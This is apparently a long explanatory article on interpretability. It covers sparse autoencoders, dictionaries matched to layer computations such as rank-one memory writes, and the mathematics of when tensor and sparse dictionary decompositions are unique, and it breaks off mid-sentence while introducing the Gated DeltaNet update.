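# Do dictionary features shaped to a layer's computation describe the network more faithfully?

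## What does it mean to shape features to a layer, and how would one judge the result?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from these numbers and the network's weights. Its standard tool is the sparse dictionary, a learned set of building blocks called atoms, a few of which at a time add up to roughly the numbers the network computed. In a flat dictionary the atoms are unconstrained vectors regardless of what the layer does with its input, whereas in a matched dictionary the atoms, or the procedure that finds them, take the form of the layer's arithmetic. Whether a matched dictionary describes the network better depends on what the layers compute and on what "better" means.

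### Activations and superposition

A network's activation at a given point consists of the numbers it computes there for one token (a word or piece of a word). In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the activation is usually a vector. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector after ten layers is the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of those ten layers. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the vector has 768 entries.

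*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than its activation has dimensions, and that each feature has a direction in the space of activations rather than its own neuron. The directions overlap because there are more of them than dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular.

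Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes out the cost of the overlap. Let feature j have strength xⱼ and unit direction wⱼ, so that the activation is h = Σ xⱼwⱼ. Projecting h onto the direction of feature i gives

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xⱼ.

The first term is the strength we want to measure, and the sum is interference from the other features. Suppose five feature directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 removes every false reading. If two non-neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, above the threshold. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

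Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when features do not outnumber neurons, and dictionaries can contain interpretable atoms even when the network has no superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis holds, every activation is a short sum drawn from a long list of directions, and the task is to find the list from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. For an activation x with N entries it computes

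z = σ(W(x − b)),  x̂ = Dz + b.

The first formula, the encoder, produces the sparse code z, a list of K coefficients, most of them zero. W is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and σ is a function that sets small values to zero. In the second formula, the decoder, the K columns of D are the atoms, and the code determines how much of each atom goes into the reconstruction x̂. K is much larger than N. For instance, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) used 4,096 atoms for the 768-entry activations of Pythia-160M in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*.

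Training adjusts W, D and b to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by λ. Researchers usually fix the atoms at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all coefficients and lengthening all atoms, with no gain in sparsity. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries of W(x − b), and sets the others to zero. Nelson and colleagues set k to 40.

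Sparsity is also a constraint that selects one dictionary from many that fit the activations equally well. If two atoms both contribute to every activation, one can rotate the pair within the plane they span, adjust the coefficients, and reconstruct every activation equally well, so neither atom has a fixed meaning. If most activations use only one of the two, almost any rotation destroys the sparsity, so the original pair can be identified from the data. A matched dictionary adds a second constraint, which comes from the layer.

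### Outer products and rank

The most common added constraint concerns matrices. The outer product of two vectors u and v, written uvᵀ, is the matrix that contains every entry of u multiplied by every entry of v. For u = (1, 2, 3) and v = (4, 0, 5) it is

```
 4   0   5
 8   0  10
12   0  15
```

Every row is a multiple of v. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so this matrix has rank one. The 3×3 identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has rank three.

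A flat atom for 3×3 matrices has nine free numbers and can equal any such matrix. A rank-one atom has only five, because u and v have three numbers each but share a scale (doubling u and halving v leaves the matrix unchanged). The gap widens for larger matrices. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) built dictionaries for 128×128 memory matrices, where a flat atom takes 16,384 parameters and a rank-one atom takes 256.

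Limiting atoms to rank one saves parameters, but more importantly, it prevents an atom from combining several unrelated outer products. A flat atom can do this and still reduce the reconstruction error, which is Young's reason for avoiding flat atoms in such a layer. But if the network's real unit has rank two, rank-one atoms can only capture it in pieces.

### What the layers compute

The right constraint depends on the layer, and four kinds of layer matter here. In the table, h is an activation, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and each W is a learned matrix.

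| Layer | Operation at token t | Form that an atom can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gated MLP | W₂(σ(W₁h) ⊙ W₃h) | quadratic form hᵀBh |
| Attention head | Σₛ Aₜₛ WₒWᵥhₛ, summed over tokens s | head with a one-dimensional projection |
| Recurrent layer with outer-product write | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜΔvₜᵀ | rank-one matrix |
| Recurrent layer with diagonal update | adds diag(Bₜ)xₜ, times a step size, to the state | vector of separate coefficients |

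A gated MLP multiplies two linear projections of the same activation h, after applying a nonlinearity σ to one of them. Without σ, the layer is called bilinear, and each product has the form (a·h)(c·h) = hᵀ(acᵀ)h, which is a quadratic form whose matrix is an outer product. The quadratic form only approximates a layer that keeps σ.

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes weights Aₜₛ from the similarity between a query at token t and a key at token s, projects each activation hₛ into a low-dimensional space, and adds the weighted results to the activation at t. The smallest such unit is a head with a single dimension.

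Recurrent layers carry a memory from token to token. In Gated DeltaNet, a design that the Qwen3.5 language models use, the memory is a matrix S. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) describes the update. The layer derives a key k, a value v and a query q from the current activation. It computes r = Sᵀk, the value that the memory currently returns for this key. It then scales the error v − r by a factor β between 0 and 1 to get Δv = β(v − r). Finally, it shrinks the old memory by a factor α and adds the outer product kΔvᵀ. When the layer reads the memory with a query q, this addition contributes Δv multiplied by k·q, which measures how well the key and query match.

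Young groups the same terms differently, counting the correction as part of the decay and treating βkvᵀ as the native write, the matrix that the layer itself adds at one token. The added matrix has rank one under either grouping. Young describes the update of Mamba-2, another recurrent design, as diagonal, meaning that each input number gets its own coefficient and none of them mix. A matched atom for that update is a vector.

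### Three places to match

A researcher can match a dictionary to a layer through the shape of the dictionary's atoms, the form of its encoder, or its training target. These choices are independent, and researchers who report a gain from "matching" have often changed only one of them, or several at once.

The decoder determines the shape of the atoms. In Young's dictionary for Gated DeltaNet, each atom is an outer product, so a single atom can replace a native write.

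The encoder decides when an atom is active. An ordinary encoder gives each atom one weight for every entry of the memory matrix. A bilinear encoder gives each atom two vectors and multiplies the memory by one on the left and the other on the right, much as the layer does when it reads. At equal size, sparsity and training budget, 32% of the atoms were never active under Young's bilinear encoder, against 80% in a flat dictionary. Pilot runs that combined rank-one atoms with an ordinary encoder also had the higher rate of inactive atoms. The pilots were not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that the bilinear encoder kept more atoms active and that the rank-one shape contributed little.

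The training target is what the dictionary has to predict. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. A transcoder receives a layer's input and predicts the layer's output:

h_out ≈ Dz + b′,  z = σ(Wh_in + b).

Its atoms can be plain vectors and its encoder nearly linear, in which case only the target matches the layer. Young's work has the opposite combination, where the atoms have the shape of a single write but training fits them to the whole memory S, which holds what remains of many writes.

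### Identifiability

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to differences that do not matter, namely the order, sign and scale of the atoms. Nelson and colleagues give a definition that one can check on a real network. Train two SAEs independently on the same distribution of activations, with dictionaries D and D′ and encoders f and f′. The model is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some reordering Π of the atoms, sign flips allowed, satisfies

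‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z

for almost every activation x. The two tolerances ε say how near is near enough.

The second condition does not follow from the first. If a dictionary has the three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two can be active at a time, the activation (2, 1) can be written as twice the first atom plus the second, or as the first plus the third. Two encoders could therefore share this dictionary but select different atoms for the same activation. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs activations equally accurately but selects different atoms.

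A stricter sense of the word assumes that the activations arise from some true dictionary, and requires that training recover it. Nobody can check this directly on a language model. Separate training runs must find the same dictionary to meet this standard, because two different dictionaries cannot both be the true one. But the runs could all find the same wrong dictionary, so agreement between them does not prove that they recovered the true one.

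To measure agreement, researchers compare atoms by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm pairs the atoms of one run with those of the other to maximize total similarity. Researchers can then report the average over all pairs or the cross-seed match, which is the share of atoms whose partner is nearly identical, often with a cut-off of 0.9. That cut-off still allows an angle of up to about 26 degrees between vectors. When atoms are rank-one matrices, their cosine is the product of the cosines of the two pairs of vectors, so atoms whose vectors have a cosine of 0.9 on both sides have a cosine of only 0.81 and fall below the same cut-off.

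The corresponding test for the stricter sense is whether an SAE recovers known units. A researcher generates artificial activations from a dictionary they made, trains an SAE on them, and counts how many of the original directions closely match a learned atom.

### Faithfulness

An atom is faithful if it represents something the network computes. Zhao requires it to track the computation the model uses, and treats good reconstruction as insufficient evidence that it does. The evidence has to come from interventions.

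Ablation tests whether an atom is necessary for the behaviour it supposedly supports, by setting the atom's coefficient to zero and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Steering tests whether the atom is sufficient, by adding it to an activation and checking whether the behaviour appears. Both tests can mislead, because another atom may compensate for the ablated one, and steering may create an activation unlike any the network produces by itself.

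A replacement test puts the dictionary's version of an activation into the running network and measures how much the output changes. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions over the next token, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when they are identical. One can also replace everything at once and measure how much of the network's performance remains. Suppose the network's loss is 3.0, rises to 7.0 when the layer's output is deleted, and is 3.4 when the reconstruction is used instead. The reconstruction recovers 90% of the difference. A high figure is evidence for the dictionary as a whole but doesn't show whether any single atom means anything.

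Young tests atoms one at a time by removing the native write at a chosen token, inserting the most active atom multiplied by its coefficient, and letting the network continue. One control deletes the write and inserts nothing, and another inserts a random atom with the same coefficient. Young then counts how often the learned atom gives a lower KL divergence than deletion. The controls are essential because a small KL divergence could mean only that the write hardly mattered. Beating deletion is still a modest standard, since an atom can do so and change the output considerably.

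The more familiar tests also need controls. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which the atoms or the encoder stayed at or near their random starting values. On a test of targeted edits to a model's behaviour, these baselines scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A good score on this test therefore gives little reason to call learned atoms faithful.

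### Why a low reconstruction error settles neither

Most dictionaries are trained for low reconstruction error, which papers often report as the share of variance explained (one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations). But Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction carries up to 99.9% of the variance in some models. A dictionary that captures this direction can explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss a third of the variance in all other directions.

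The score is a poor guide even without such an extreme direction. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7–9% of the directions, nearly all from among the most frequent, while TopK recovered 43%.

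Young's experiments show the problem on real layers, for both properties. On a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, the atoms passed the replacement test, beating deletion at 92.4% of the tested positions. But they were not identifiable, since fewer than 1% had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any atom from a run with another random seed. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the same recipe reached a lower reconstruction error (5.6 × 10⁻⁶ against 2.2 × 10⁻⁵), but the atoms beat deletion at only 48% of positions, no better than chance. Poor reconstruction is therefore an unlikely cause of the failure, although raw errors on two different models are not strictly comparable and the test on the larger model covered one head and 600 positions. Young attributes the failure to training the dictionary to rebuild the accumulated memory, which did not align its atoms with individual writes.

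A method can also be stable without being faithful. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, gives the same answer on the same data every time, apart from the sign. Young compared the top PCA direction of the writes with the native write at positions where three well-studied atoms were active. The cosines were −0.216, −0.045 and −0.075, so the PCA direction was only weakly aligned with what the layer had written. In the benchmarks that Barez and colleagues review, PCA also did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at steering a model and at detecting concepts.

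## When does mathematics allow only one decomposition?

We can expect separate training runs to find the same atoms only if a single dictionary fits the data best. Otherwise, the random starting values can determine which of several equally good dictionaries a run finds. Mathematicians have proved uniqueness using two kinds of constraint, which require atoms to be outer products or codes to have few nonzero coefficients. The best dictionary is not unique without at least one of these constraints.

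### Rotation ambiguity

Put the activations of many tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix M. A flat dictionary that reconstructs them without error factors this matrix as M = AB, where the columns of A are the atoms and each column of B holds one token's coefficients. But for any invertible matrix R,

M = AB = (AR)(R⁻¹B),

so the columns of AR are atoms that reconstruct every activation just as well. The usual name for this is rotation ambiguity, although R can also stretch and shear. A 2×2 matrix already shows it:

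```
1 1     1 0     0 1
0 1  =  0 0  +  0 1

1 1     1 1     0 0
0 1  =  0 0  +  0 1
```

All four matrices on the right are outer products. Their columns are multiples of (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the first sum, and of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the second. The second atom's direction differs by 45 degrees between the two sums, but both fit perfectly.

The same thing happens to every matrix of rank two. Koiran and Oliveira (2025), in *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem*, give a short proof. If M = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, then also

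M = u₁(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + (u₂ − u₁)v₂ᵀ,

and these are different outer products. Restricting atoms to rank one is therefore not enough by itself. If a recurrent layer's memory holds the sum of two writes, the memory matrix at that moment does not determine what the two writes were.

PCA requires atoms to be perpendicular, which makes the decomposition unique but can make it wrong. If the true atoms in the example were (1, 0) and (1, 1), PCA could not return them, because they are not perpendicular.

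### The CP decomposition

The ambiguity usually disappears if the same outer products occur in several matrices in different proportions. Call the matrix above T₁, and suppose that a second matrix T₂ contains the first outer product of the first sum twice and the other one three times:

```
         1 0         0 1     2 3
T₂ = 2 · 0 0  +  3 · 0 1  =  0 3
```

The outer products in the rival sum can only produce matrices whose two top entries are equal. The top entries of T₂ are 2 and 3, so these outer products can produce T₁ but not T₂.

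A stack of K matrices of size I×J is a three-way array, or tensor, and the matrices are its slices. The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition writes the entries of such an array as

tᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ aᵢᵣ bⱼᵣ cₖᵣ, with r running from 1 to R,

for the smallest possible R, which is the rank of the array. Each term is an outer product of three vectors aᵣ, bᵣ and cᵣ, and these vectors are the columns of three factor matrices A, B and C. In the example, c₁ = (1, 2) and c₂ = (1, 3). If the slices are a layer's memory matrices at different tokens, then aᵣbᵣᵀ is a rank-one atom and cᵣ lists its coefficients, token by token. The decomposition is unique if the array determines all terms apart from their order and the scale of the vectors within each.

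Uniqueness also depends on using the right number of terms. With one extra term, any term can be split into two by dividing its b into b′ and b − b′, and there are infinitely many choices of b′. The theorems below therefore describe a dictionary whose size equals the rank of the array, and a researcher training a dictionary has to guess that size.

### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal published the best-known test for uniqueness in 1977. It uses the Kruskal rank k_A of a matrix A, which is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have Kruskal rank 2. If (2, 0) replaces (1, 1), the ordinary rank is still 2, but the Kruskal rank drops to 1 because two columns are parallel. Kruskal's theorem states that a decomposition with R terms is unique, and that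 no shorter one exists, if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2.

The example has R = 2 and Kruskal ranks 2, 2 and 2. Their sum is 6, exactly what the condition demands.

Now let T₂ be twice T₁, so that both terms have the third vector (1, 2). Then k_C = 1 and the sum is 5, one less than the condition requires. The decomposition is not unique, because the rival pair also reproduces T₁ and, with doubled coefficients, T₂. A weaker inequality would therefore not guarantee uniqueness in general.

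Uniqueness fails because two terms with a common third vector merge into (a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ) ∘ c, where ∘ is the outer product, and the rank-two matrix in brackets can be split into two rank-one terms in many ways. In a dictionary, two rank-one atoms are therefore inseparable if their coefficients keep the same ratio at every token. The same argument applies to the other two positions. If two atoms write different values v₁ and v₂ under the same key k, every mixture of kv₁ᵀ and kv₂ᵀ is also an outer product with k, so the rank-one form cannot separate these atoms, however differently the network uses them.

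The number of terms may exceed every dimension of the array. For example, a 4×4×4 array whose factors all have Kruskal rank 4 passes the test with five terms, since 4 + 4 + 4 = 2·5 + 2. But the test is computationally demanding. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) point out in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* that computing a Kruskal rank has combinatorial complexity, because it involves so many subsets of columns.

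A subtler danger is that a shorter decomposition might exist in the limit. For two independent vectors a and b, the array a∘a∘b + a∘b∘a + b∘a∘a has rank three. The two-term array

n(a + b/n)∘(a + b/n)∘(a + b/n) − n a∘a∘a

nevertheless comes as close to it as one likes when n grows. The two terms become enormous and nearly cancel, so a procedure that only minimizes error could chase them forever. Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, prove that Kruskal's condition excludes this. No shorter decomposition approximates such an array arbitrarily well, even if the sum of the Kruskal ranks is only 2R + 1.

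### Jennrich's algorithm

An older and simpler special case shows how the third dimension removes the ambiguity. If the vectors aᵣ are linearly independent, the vectors bᵣ are linearly independent, and no two of the vectors cᵣ are parallel, then Jennrich's algorithm, also called simultaneous diagonalization, computes the decomposition.

1. Form two weighted sums of the slices, with random weights x and y. Every slice is A times a diagonal matrix times Bᵀ, so the sums are T_x = A D_x Bᵀ and T_y = A D_y Bᵀ. Entry r on the diagonal of D_x is ⟨x, cᵣ⟩.
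2. Multiply T_x by the inverse of T_y (or by its pseudoinverse, if it has no inverse). This eliminates B and leaves T_x T_y⁻¹ = A D_x D_y⁻¹ A⁻¹.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of this product, the vectors that it only rescales. They are the columns of A, and their eigenvalues are the ratios ⟨x, cᵣ⟩ / ⟨y, cᵣ⟩.
4. Obtain the columns of B in the same way from the transpose of T_y⁻¹T_x, and pair each bᵣ with the aᵣ that has the same eigenvalue.
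5. With A and B known, the entries of the array are linear in C, so solve a linear system for C.

Uniqueness comes from step 3. Since no two cᵣ are parallel, random weights make all the ratios different with probability one, so each eigenvector has its own eigenvalue and is fixed apart from its scale. Replacing A with AR would turn the diagonal matrix D_x D_y⁻¹ into R⁻¹D_x D_y⁻¹R, which is diagonal only if R only reorders and rescales columns.

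In the 2×2 example one can skip the random weights and use the slices directly:

```
T₂T₁⁻¹ =  2 1
          0 3
```

The eigenvectors are the original atoms, (1, 0) with eigenvalue 2 and (1, 1) with eigenvalue 3. The eigenvalue 2 means that T₂ contains the first outer product twice as strongly as T₁ does, so T₂ − 2T₁ cancels it and leaves only the second. Likewise, T₂ − 3T₁ leaves only the first, with a minus sign. If T₂ is twice T₁, the product is twice the identity matrix, so every vector is an eigenvector and the decomposition is ambiguous again.

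Robert Jennrich did not discover the algorithm. Koiran and Oliveira trace the uniqueness theorem to a 1970 report by Richard Harshman, who credited Jennrich, but they write that the algorithm was apparently first published in 1993.

The method is fast, but Jennrich's conditions limit R to the smaller of I and J. Finding the rank of an arbitrary three-way array is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method for all arrays. Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan generalize the cancellation idea to arrays that meet only Kruskal's condition in *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*. They use a random projection to compress the dimension whose factor has the smallest Kruskal rank, k, down to size k, then take slices along it. A weighted sum of these slices has the lowest possible rank exactly when the weights cancel k − 1 terms. The weights that cancel a given term form a hyperplane,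 so the lowest-rank points are where k − 1 hyperplanes cross. The algorithm reconstructs the hyperplanes from these crossings, then the vectors from the hyperplanes.

The running time grows like the size of the array raised to a power proportional to k, so the algorithm is fast if one factor has a small Kruskal rank and impractical if all three have large ones. Bhargava and colleagues present this as the first algorithmic proof of Kruskal's theorem, but Blomenhofer and Lovitz credit an earlier one to Domanov and De Lathauwer. It remains open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can decompose every array that meets Kruskal's condition.

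### How many terms can be unique?

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and decompositions with many more terms are typically unique. Decompositions of a given size are generically unique if uniqueness holds for all factor matrices outside a set of measure zero, so factors drawn from a continuous distribution give a unique decomposition with probability one. For 4×5×6 arrays, Kruskal's theorem guarantees generic uniqueness up to 6 terms. Domanov and De Lathauwer prove it for 7 and cite a computer-assisted result that extends it to 9.

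The most relevant case for dictionaries is an array with at least as many slices as terms, since researchers have far more tokens than atoms. The factor C then generically has full column rank, meaning that all its columns are linearly independent. For 3 ≤ I ≤ J ≤ R ≤ K, Domanov and De Lathauwer show that the decomposition is generically unique if

R ≤ (I − 1)(J − 1).

Over the complex numbers this bound is exact, because uniqueness generically fails for any larger R.

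The bound has a geometric explanation. When C has full column rank, the slices span the same R-dimensional space of matrices as the outer products aᵣbᵣᵀ. The decomposition is unique if the only rank-one matrices in this space are multiples of those products. An I×J matrix has IJ free entries, while a rank-one matrix has only I + J − 1 free numbers, so having rank one imposes (I − 1)(J − 1) conditions. A space with more than (I − 1)(J − 1) dimensions is large enough to contain other rank-one matrices by chance.

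For 3×3 slices, the limit for uniqueness is four terms. *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (2011) gives a formula for the number of decompositions one term above the limit. With five terms and at least six slices, there are six decompositions, because the five-dimensional space contains six rank-one matrices and any five of them can serve as the atoms. If the five original atoms are real, the sixth matrix is real too, since complex solutions of real equations come in pairs.

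For the 128×128 memory matrices that Young studied, the limit is 127² = 16,129 atoms, without any assumption about sparsity. Koiran and Oliveira report that an efficient method by Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan decomposes generic arrays with enough slices up to a quarter of this limit, or 4,032 atoms here.

For arrays with three equal dimensions, the gap between which decompositions are unique and which can be computed is much wider. *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024) gives the rank of a typical n×n×n array as n³/(3n − 2), rounded up, except that the rank is 5 for n = 3. Decompositions below this typical rank are identifiable in many cases, according to *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025). Algorithms handle far fewer terms, with Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024) coming close to 2n in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition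 via Koszul-Young Flattenings*.

They rearrange the array into a large square matrix so that each outer product contributes a fixed amount of rank, and the rank of the matrix then gives the number of terms. In the simplest version, the matrix has size 3n and each term contributes rank 2, so the method can count at most 3n/2 terms. Larger versions raise this limit towards 2n, and they also prove that no rearrangement of this type can exceed 2n. Some formulas in the table hold for large n, and the last column applies them to n = 100 as an illustration.

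| Result for n×n×n arrays | Largest number of terms | n = 100 | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennrich's algorithm | n | 100 | yes |
| *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* | 4n/3 | 133 | yes |
| Kruskal's theorem | 3n/2 − 1 | 149 | not in general |
| Kothari and colleagues | just under 2n | just under 200 | yes |
| Methods for independent random factors | about n^1.5 | about 1,000 | yes |
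| Generic uniqueness | n³/(3n − 2) − n | 3,255 | none known |

The methods for random factors rely on independent random vectors being nearly perpendicular. Generic uniqueness assumes much less, but it excludes special arrangements, such as two atoms with the same key. A trained network is not a random draw, and if it learned many such pairs, the generic bound would not apply to it.

### How much noise the theorems tolerate

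All these results assume that the decomposition reproduces the array exactly. A small change to the running example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Let T₂ contain the outer products with coefficients 2 and 2.01 instead of 2 and 3. The third vectors (1, 2) and (1, 2.01) are not parallel, so Kruskal's condition still holds, and Jennrich's algorithm still finds the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1). The top right entry of T₂ is now 2.01. If a measurement error lowers it to 2.00, then

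```
T₂T₁⁻¹ =  2  0
          0  2.01
```

and the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An error of half a percent in one entry has turned an atom by 45 degrees.

Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, therefore replace the Kruskal rank with a robust version. It is the largest k such that every set of k columns has a smallest singular value of at least 1/τ. The smallest singular value measures how far the columns are from being dependent, so nearly parallel columns satisfy this only for a large τ. Suppose that the robust Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2R + 2 and that all columns have bounded length. Then any other decomposition into R terms with bounded columns that comes within ε of the array has factors within ε′ of the original ones, up to order and scale. The permitted error is

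ε = ε′ / (R⁶ · ϑ_A · ϑ_B · ϑ_C),

where each ϑ is a polynomial in τ, the bounds on column length and the size of the array. The error is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries.

The noise must be small, but only polynomially small. Kruskal's own proof would lose a factor of roughly τn at every step of an induction, so the permitted noise would shrink exponentially. The polynomial bound is still severe. For R = 100 terms and a tolerance ε′ of 0.1, the factor R⁶ alone reduces ε to 10⁻¹³. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a particular array may tolerate far more noise. However, the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data left about 29% of the variance unexplained, so the guarantee is still far from practical conditions.

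The guarantee also covers only alternative decompositions with bounded columns, which excludes those with pairs of huge terms that nearly cancel. It applies only in the range of Kruskal's theorem. Bhaskara and colleagues describe a robust version of the much larger generic bounds as an open problem, and Kothari and colleagues leave the stability of their algorithm to future work.

### Tucker and block-term decompositions

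Outer products are not the only way to decompose an array, and the alternatives show which part of the CP form is responsible for uniqueness. The Tucker decomposition allows every column of A to combine with every column of B and every column of C:

tᵢⱼₖ = Σ_{p,q,r} g_{pqr} aᵢₚ bⱼ_q cₖᵣ.

The numbers g form a smaller array called the core. If we replace A with AR, for any invertible R, and multiply the core by R⁻¹ along its first dimension, the two changes cancel and the full array stays the same. The same is true of B and C, so the data determine at most the spaces their columns span. Requiring perpendicular columns doesn't make the decomposition unique, since R can still be any rotation.

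A CP decomposition is a Tucker decomposition whose core is zero wherever p, q and r are not all equal. Multiplying such a core by R⁻¹ generally makes some of those zeros nonzero, so the vectors can no longer be transformed by an arbitrary R. Without this restriction on how the vectors combine, a third dimension would not make the decomposition unique.

Block-term decompositions relax the restriction less. In the version closest to dictionaries, each term is Mᵣ ∘ cᵣ, where Mᵣ is a matrix of some low rank Lᵣ instead of rank one. This form is appropriate if the network's real units are matrices of rank two or three. Koiran and Oliveira prove that the decomposition is unique if the column spaces of the Mᵣ are independent and the row spaces are too. No two cᵣ are parallel, because blocks with parallel cᵣ are by definition merged into one. The proof extends Jennrich's argument to repeated eigenvalues.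 Two rank-one terms with parallel third vectors share an eigenvalue, so the algorithm finds the plane their vectors span instead of two separate directions. The block is determined, but its division into outer products is not, since Mᵣ = AᵣBᵣᵀ = (AᵣR)(R⁻¹Bᵣᵀ) for any invertible R. So if rank-one atoms split a rank-two unit between them, the data need not determine the pieces.

These conditions are strict, because independent column and row spaces limit the total rank of all blocks to the smaller dimension of the slices. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor into multilinear* (2018) gives weaker conditions, which allow an eigenvalue computation even if none of the factor matrices has full column rank. A criterion by De Lathauwer, with a new proof in *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013), resembles the geometric argument for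 outer products. Under this criterion, if the array has enough slices, the decomposition is unique exactly when no weighted sum of a group of blocks has a rank as low as that of a block in the group, except for multiples of a single block.

### Uniqueness from sparsity

A flat dictionary has no outer products to rely on, so any guarantee has to come from the code. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every activation is exactly x = Dz, where D has m atoms and z has at most k nonzero coefficients. They also impose the spark condition:

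if Dz = Dz′ and both codes have at most k nonzero coefficients, then z = z′.

The difference z − z′ can have up to 2k nonzero entries, so the condition holds if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, that is, if D has a Kruskal rank of at least 2k. The earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) violates it for k = 2. The condition is easy to satisfy in high dimensions. Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions with 40 active, and almost every dictionary of that size satisfies the condition because any 80 directions drawn at random are linearly independent.

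Under these assumptions, enough activations determine both the dictionary and all codes up to order and scale. Any other dictionary with m columns that reproduces the activations with k-sparse codes must therefore be a reordered and rescaled copy, even if we don't assume that it satisfies the spark condition.

1. All activations that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in the plane that these atoms span. In general, each choice of k atoms gives a k-dimensional subspace.
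2. The rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of atoms. If enough activations lie in one plane, at least two that point in different directions must use the same rival pair, so this pair spans the same plane.
3. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 and the plane of atoms 1 and 3 meet in a line, the line of atom 1. The matching rival planes meet in the same line, so a rival atom lies on it as well.

Step 2 requires a great deal of data. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k atoms from m. The strongest version of the theorem uses k·C(m, k)² activations, with codes that work for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition. If the dictionary is fixed and the coefficients are random, k + 1 activations for each choice of atoms suffice with probability one, for a total of (k + 1)·C(m, k). For ten atoms with two active, the two counts are 4,050 and 135. For 4,096 atoms with 40 active, the smaller count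 is about 10⁹⁸.

No dataset approaches that size, so the theorem cannot certify a dictionary on this scale. But the counts are sufficient, not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer cite computer experiments in which much less data was enough. The same experiments suggest that sparse dictionary learning still works with some measurement error, although the proofs cover only exact data. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the unique solution. It implies that any method that reconstructs the data with sufficiently sparse codes has found the right dictionary, but the usual training problem is non-convex, so a run can stop at a different solution.

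Sparsity and outer-product form fail in different situations. A sparse code cannot separate two atoms that are always active together, but outer-product form can if their proportions vary and their vectors are independent. Outer-product form cannot separate two atoms that share a key, but a sparse code can if the network often uses one without the other. A dictionary of rank-one atoms with a sparse code combines both constraints, so each can resolve cases that the other cannot.

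## Do rank-one atoms suit layers that write rank-one matrices into memory?

Young's WriteSAE, which combines rank-one atoms with a sparse code, is the most direct attempt so far to give features the shape of what a recurrent layer writes. Its main result is that replacing one of the layer's writes with an atom can disturb the model's predictions less than removing the write. In Gated DeltaNet, however, a flat dictionary does just as well if its output is then reduced to a rank-one matrix. The replacement test therefore provides little evidence about whether the atoms themselves need to be rank-one.

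### Three write rules

A recurrent layer with a matrix memory stores associations between keys and values. In this section, the key is always on the left of the outer product and the value on the right, so a write has the form kvᵀ and reading the memory S with a query q returns Sᵀq. Young's formulas switch between this order and the reverse.

The Gated DeltaNet update, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced, is in this order

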